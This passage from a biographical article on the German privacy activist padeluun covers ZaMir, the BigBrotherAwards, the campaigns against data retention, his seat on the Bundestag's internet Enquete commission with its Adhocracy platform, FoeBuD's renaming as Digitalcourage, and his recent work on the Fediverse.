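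Gessen concluded that the activists and independent journalists had succeeded in getting connected, but that this did not seem to have brought the end of the war any closer. In Pakrac, a divided town in Croatia, Kat and other volunteers had spent two years rebuilding houses and teaching e-mail when Croatian forces overran the town in May 1995 and used the volunteers' office as a base. Horvitz, too, accepted that a network alone cannot prevent a war, but thought it could correct false beliefs before one began. ZaMir's history can't confirm or refute this, because the network started a year after the war began. In *Conflict and Co-Operation in the Virtual Community*, a study of ZaMir and other networks, the sociologist Stubbs (1998) rejects the idea that the medium is liberating by nature and suggests that e-mail may work best as part of local efforts at social change. The campaign for the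 ten prisoners fits this well, since people in Croatia knew the case and found allies abroad through the network.

The claim that communication is peace work is strongest when it is modest. A letter from a brother mattered whether or not it shortened the siege, and the groups in Zagreb and Belgrade could keep working together while their governments were at war.

By January 1996 the telephone lines between Zagreb and Belgrade were open again, which removed the main reason for sending letters through Germany. The Zagreb group gave up its mailbox in 1998 and continued on the web. In May 1999 the Berlin newspaper taz reported a plan to revive the mailbox system for refugees from Kosovo.

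## Campaigns, parliament, a new name and his present role

As people left the mailboxes for the web, FoeBuD turned to campaigning for privacy. In 2000 it organised the first German BigBrotherAwards, negative prizes for privacy offenders. According to padeluun's profile on the awards' website, 19 countries have had such awards.

The awards imitate an ordinary prize-giving, with a jury, categories and a ceremony in Bielefeld, but the speech in honour of the winner explains what the winner has done wrong. In 2013 Tangens and padeluun wrote the speech for Google, which won in the category "global data collection". FIfF (2013), an association of computer professionals, printed it in its journal along with speeches by Rolf Gössner on public authorities and Sönke Hilbrans on business. These speeches have content, which padeluun had once complained about in a film. The organisers leave little open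 except how the winner responds, whereas in frame design the artist leaves the content to other people.

Payback, a German bonus scheme, gives shoppers points and can record their purchases under their card number. FoeBuD registered a Payback card in its own name and issued copies with the same number, in a design that mimicked Payback's. Anyone who used this "Privacy Card" collected points for FoeBuD, and all the users' purchases went into one customer profile. With some 2,000 copies in use, the profile no longer described any individual shopper. Payback then cancelled the registration and the contract.

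This was fairly pure frame design, since the shoppers made the work by buying their groceries. But they did so inside Payback's system, and Payback could end it at any time, much as a system operator could throw out a caller. The card worked better as a demonstration of what a customer profile is than as protection, because a shopper could have left it at home. FoeBuD ran the project as an association, so it does not count as padeluun's own work.

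### Offices rather than barricades

The campaign against data retention attracted far more people. From January 2008, a German law required telecom companies to store everyone's connection data for six months in case the authorities needed it. padeluun represented FoeBuD in the Arbeitskreis Vorratsdatenspeicherung, an alliance of more than 50 groups opposed to the law. That March, the Federal Constitutional Court issued an interim ruling that companies could keep storing the data but could give it to investigators only in cases of serious crime.

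A week later, Steinke (2008) interviewed padeluun for the left-wing weekly Jungle World in *Bürostrukturen statt Barrikaden* and asked whether the alliance now needed a new subject. He replied that the court had only reduced the immediate danger of police access and had not yet ruled on the alliance's other objection, that companies were storing the data of people who were not suspected of anything. The court struck down the law two years later.

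He was too optimistic about online searches, in which the police secretly search a suspect's computer over the internet. The court had permitted them under strict conditions, and he thought the legal and technical obstacles together made them impossible in practice. Parliament gave the federal police this power before the end of the year.

Steinke also asked why the alliance said so little about the purposes of surveillance, such as keeping refugees out. padeluun answered that keeping such a movement going partly depended on simplifying things, and that data retention mobilised people because it affected all of them. He added that the total registration of asylum seekers still mattered, and that one of the first BigBrotherAwards had gone to the central register of foreigners. This tactic is sensible, and FoeBuD's membership had tripled in two years. But it disadvantages the people whom the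 state watches most closely, because a campaign about surveillance that affects everyone does little to address the surveillance aimed only at them.

His attitude to the state had changed as well. At a demonstration in Berlin he had thanked the police for protecting the marchers. He told Steinke that the state he had fought in the 1980s no longer existed, because many people shaped by Nazi Germany had gone and many from the protest movement of 1968 now worked in its institutions. His idea of revolution was to rename some offices, so that the federal chancellor would become the "federal coordinator". When Steinke asked what this would change about surveillance, padeluun said "Ultimately nothing," although he also wanted to limit the coordinator's means and thought the new title would encourage a different approach to politics.

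The proposal is close to BIONIC's rule of limited rights for system operators, though it sounds like a joke. According to padeluun, FoeBuD had radical aims but preferred building office structures to barricades.

A second retention law, from 2015, also failed in the courts. The parties that formed a government in 2025 agreed to make companies store IP addresses, which identify internet connections, for three months. Digitalcourage was still fighting general data retention in June 2026, according to its entry in the Lobbyregister, the official register of lobbyists (*Digitalcourage e.V.*, 2026).

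### A seat on the Enquete commission

In March 2010 the Bundestag, the German parliament, set up an Enquete commission on "Internet and Digital Society", with 17 members of parliament and 17 outside experts. *Enquete-Kommission Internet und digitale Gesellschaft* (Gollatz, Herweg and Hofmann, 2015) describes such commissions as a place for politicians and experts to examine matters too broad for ordinary parliamentary work. Hofmann sat on this one herself. The parliamentary group of the FDP, a liberal party then governing with the conservative CDU/CSU, named padeluun to the commission, according to the member list in its final report, *Schlussbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2013).

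The experts were supposed to be independent, but padeluun found that the parliamentary groups expected them to vote as the groups wanted. Experts even needed their group's help to print a document. He had underestimated this dependence, and he had not expected that it would often leave him with the deciding vote.

According to the membership list, the governing parties and their experts had 18 votes when everyone was present, and the opposition and its experts had 16. If padeluun changed sides, the vote was 17 to 17, and a tied motion fails. He could stop a government text on his own, but he needed another defector or an absent colleague to get an opposition text through. According to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, the Social Democrats' parliamentary group, the coalition lost several votes on copyright in the commission because some of its own experts sided with the opposition. The group did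 not name them, but padeluun may well have been one.

He wrote afterwards that he could please nobody in this position, because he would negotiate passages out of a text and vote for the rest in return, while outsiders saw only the vote. He also complained that the opposition gave him little support and that people tried to put public pressure on him. Alvar Freude, an expert named by the SPD, thought the coalition controlled its experts' votes "surprisingly well". Both may be right, since it is hard to tell a vote agreed in a private bargain from one cast out of obedience.

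### How the public got in

The Bundestag had told the commission to involve the public "to a special degree". In the founding debate, the conservative Michael Kretschmer suggested thinking of citizens as an 18th expert. padeluun liked the idea and proposed that the commission use software for "liquid democracy", in which citizens can take part in decisions between elections. He favoured the program Liquid Feedback, but a working group chose Adhocracy, free software from the non-profit association Liquid Democracy. On 13 September 2010 the commission unanimously approved a plan for online participation.

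On 27 January 2011 the Council of Elders, which manages parliament's internal affairs, rejected an offer from the Bundestag's own online contractor to install Adhocracy. It objected that this would be expensive and take a long time. Three opposition groups and Freude later blamed a lack of political will in the governing parties. *Deutsche Netzpolitik* (Ermert 2013), a journalist's assessment of the commission, attributes this charge to the commission itself, but it comes from a supplementary text that only those groups and Freude signed. padeluun suspected that the reason was one of principle. Under the constitution, members of parliament are bound only by their conscience, and in his interpretation, the Bundestag's leadership took this to mean that they should be independent of what voters wanted.

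padeluun and four other experts then put forward a motion of their own. The others were Nicole Simon, named by the CDU/CSU, Constanze Kurz by the Left, Markus Beckedahl by the Greens, and Freude, so each of the five parliamentary groups had named one of them. Simon, Kurz and colleagues, in *Online-Beteiligung der Öffentlichkeit*, offered to provide Adhocracy with its developers' help, free of charge and within two days. The commission's secretariat would be responsible for it as an official tool. Citizens would be able to comment on drafts, propose alternatives, submit their own texts and vote. The five also asked the commission to put its drafts online as early and completely as possible, and to start with provisional procedures so that nothing caused another delay.

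The commission adopted the motion, and the platform went online on 24 February 2011, exactly four weeks after the refusal. Liquid Democracy ran it on a server outside parliament and later paid for the server too. Up to 15 volunteers worked on it at a time.

padeluun called this "hacking" the Bundestag's presidium and the Council of Elders. The word is a little grand for a motion that passed by the normal rules, with votes from the governing parties. But the method does resemble the hackers' model railway, which answered the telephone without any connection to the post office's line. The Council had refused to pay for installing the software on parliament's website, and the experts offered it free on somebody else's server. padeluun had pushed for such a tool from the start, but he shares the credit for getting it running with the other four and the volunteers.

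### What the 18th expert achieved

Anyone with an e-mail address could register in a few minutes, join any of the commission's 12 project groups, make proposals and vote on other people's. More than 3,250 people had registered by the end, fewer than the commission had hoped. They voted, commented or edited some 80,000 times, about 25 times each on average, but individual votes often drew fewer than a hundred people.

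Their influence varied widely between groups. The media literacy group adopted two proposals word for word among its 12 recommendations, both from people who worked in the field. The group on democracy and the state received 81 proposals, discussed the ten most popular and adopted the substance of two. One of these, on open government data, came from an individual citizen. The copyright group discussed 30 proposals at length and adopted none word for word. On net neutrality, neither the eight proposals nor the group's own recommendations won a majority.

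The five had got their platform, but other people decided what went into it and when. Citizens hardly ever edited the commission's texts, probably mainly because the commission's majority had decided at the outset to publish only texts on which a project group had already agreed. Liquid Democracy's staff had suggested publishing earlier drafts as well. By the time a text appeared, changing it would have reopened a compromise between the parties. padeluun, Kurz, Freude and Beckedahl, together with the opposition groups, wrote in the final report that publication had therefore mainly served to inform people. They also admitted that they had not managed to interest the media.

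Annette Mühlberg, an expert named by the Left, also saw the late publication as the main obstacle. Kurz thought instead that the members, who already had plenty of proposals of their own, could not cope with many more from outside. Wolf-Dieter Ring, a media regulator named by the CDU/CSU, was at first critical of online participation and later came to support it, but he pointed out that only a certain section of the population had taken part. This is a serious objection to treating the platform's users as "the public". It matters less if their role was to supply ideas, since the merit of the open-data proposal did not depend on how many citizens were behind it.

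Politicians from the governing parties were more enthusiastic in the end. At a panel in May 2013, they praised Adhocracy as a great leap in quality for democracy, according to *Internet-Enquete zieht bei Stiftungspodium Bilanz* (2013). The commission unanimously recommended offering such tools to other parliamentary committees that wanted them.

padeluun titled his own verdict "An Augean stable full of work". The commission had enough material for eight commissions, he thought, and spent too much time on "text Tetris", pushing blocks of text back and forth, when he would have liked more conversation. Even describing the current situation had often been a party-political disaster. He was proudest of the "many small revolutions" in how the commission worked. Some of these failed, such as his mailing lists, which the Bundestag's spam filter stopped. He also claimed credit for a text, agreed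 by all sides, on the drawbacks of the term "intellectual property".

He valued the recommendations in favour of anonymous digital cash, free software and a permanent committee on internet policy. The next Bundestag set up such a committee in 2014. Nearly all the experts had wanted one, so the success was not his alone, but it fitted the preference for office structures over barricades that he had described to Steinke.

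### A new name, and the prizes

FoeBuD became Digitalcourage on 17 November 2012, while the commission was still at work. EDRi (2012), the European umbrella group to which the association belongs, announced the change and explained that the old name, an in-joke, had become an obstacle to publicity. It parodied the post office, which no longer ran the telephones, so younger people were unlikely to get the joke. FoeBuD had also grown from a local group into one that campaigned nationally and internationally, and it had to introduce itself to strangers more often. The new name drops the joke and is easier to understand. It recalls *Zivilcourage*, the German word for the courage to stand up for one's convictions in public.

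The association shared its best-known honour, the 2008 Theodor Heuss medal, named after West Germany's first president, with other civil rights organisations. Steinke asked whether the medal was fitting, given that the foundation's board included FDP politicians and Günther Oettinger, the conservative premier of Baden-Württemberg. padeluun called it "our *Fleißkärtchen*", the little card teachers give to hard-working pupils, and thought it suited the association.

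In 1998 the Green group in the Bundestag gave the ZaMir network a prize called *SinnFormation*, a pun on "sense" and "information". Eric Bachman and the local volunteers deserve at least as much credit for that prize as the people in Bielefeld. Tangens has won several awards for her own work, according to the jury page of the BigBrotherAwards, which does not list them. Neither padeluun's profile on the same website nor his 2023 speaker biography mentions a prize given to him personally.

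### Since 2024

Daniela Schlegel and the former data protection commissioner Thilo Weichert have chaired Digitalcourage since 29 July 2024. The association's *Transparenzbericht*, an account of its finances and staff, lists padeluun as artistic lead, a post he has held since 2024, and Tangens as political director. Neither padeluun nor Tangens is among the five board members in the lobby register, but both are among the eight people who lobby for the association.

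Digitalcourage had 5,383 members in June 2025, all but 14 of them individuals. In December 2024 it had 21 paid staff, equivalent to about 12 full-time posts. Its income that year was almost €1.5 million, about 85 per cent of it from donations and membership fees. Besides data retention, it now campaigns against *Digitalzwang*, the pressure on people to use digital systems because there is no other way to get something done. It wants the constitution to include a right to live without *Digitalzwang*.

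padeluun no longer appears to sit on the BigBrotherAwards jury. His speaker biography for the hackers' camp in August 2023 still described him as a member, but the awards' current jury page lists Tangens and not him.

According to the same biography, he energetically supports the Fediverse, a network of social media sites that different people and organisations run on their own servers. The servers exchange posts through a common protocol, ActivityPub, so users of one can follow and answer users of another, much as callers of different mailboxes could write to each other through Zerberus. Digitalcourage runs several sites for public networking, including digitalcourage.social, and has added the Fediverse to its fields of interest in the lobby register.

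According to C3VOC's programme, padeluun gave a talk at the camp on how small companies could support and stabilise the Fediverse. This is a practical answer to the mailboxes' dependence on volunteers, since a company can pay someone to run a server. But small companies also close, as Zerberus GmbH did, and a successful one may sell to a larger competitor. Users could then move to another server more easily than they could leave a platform with only one owner, provided enough other servers were still running.

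He also took part in a discussion about digital money with the properties of cash, a subject he had brought from the Enquete commission. He and three other people baked waffles and philosophised about it.
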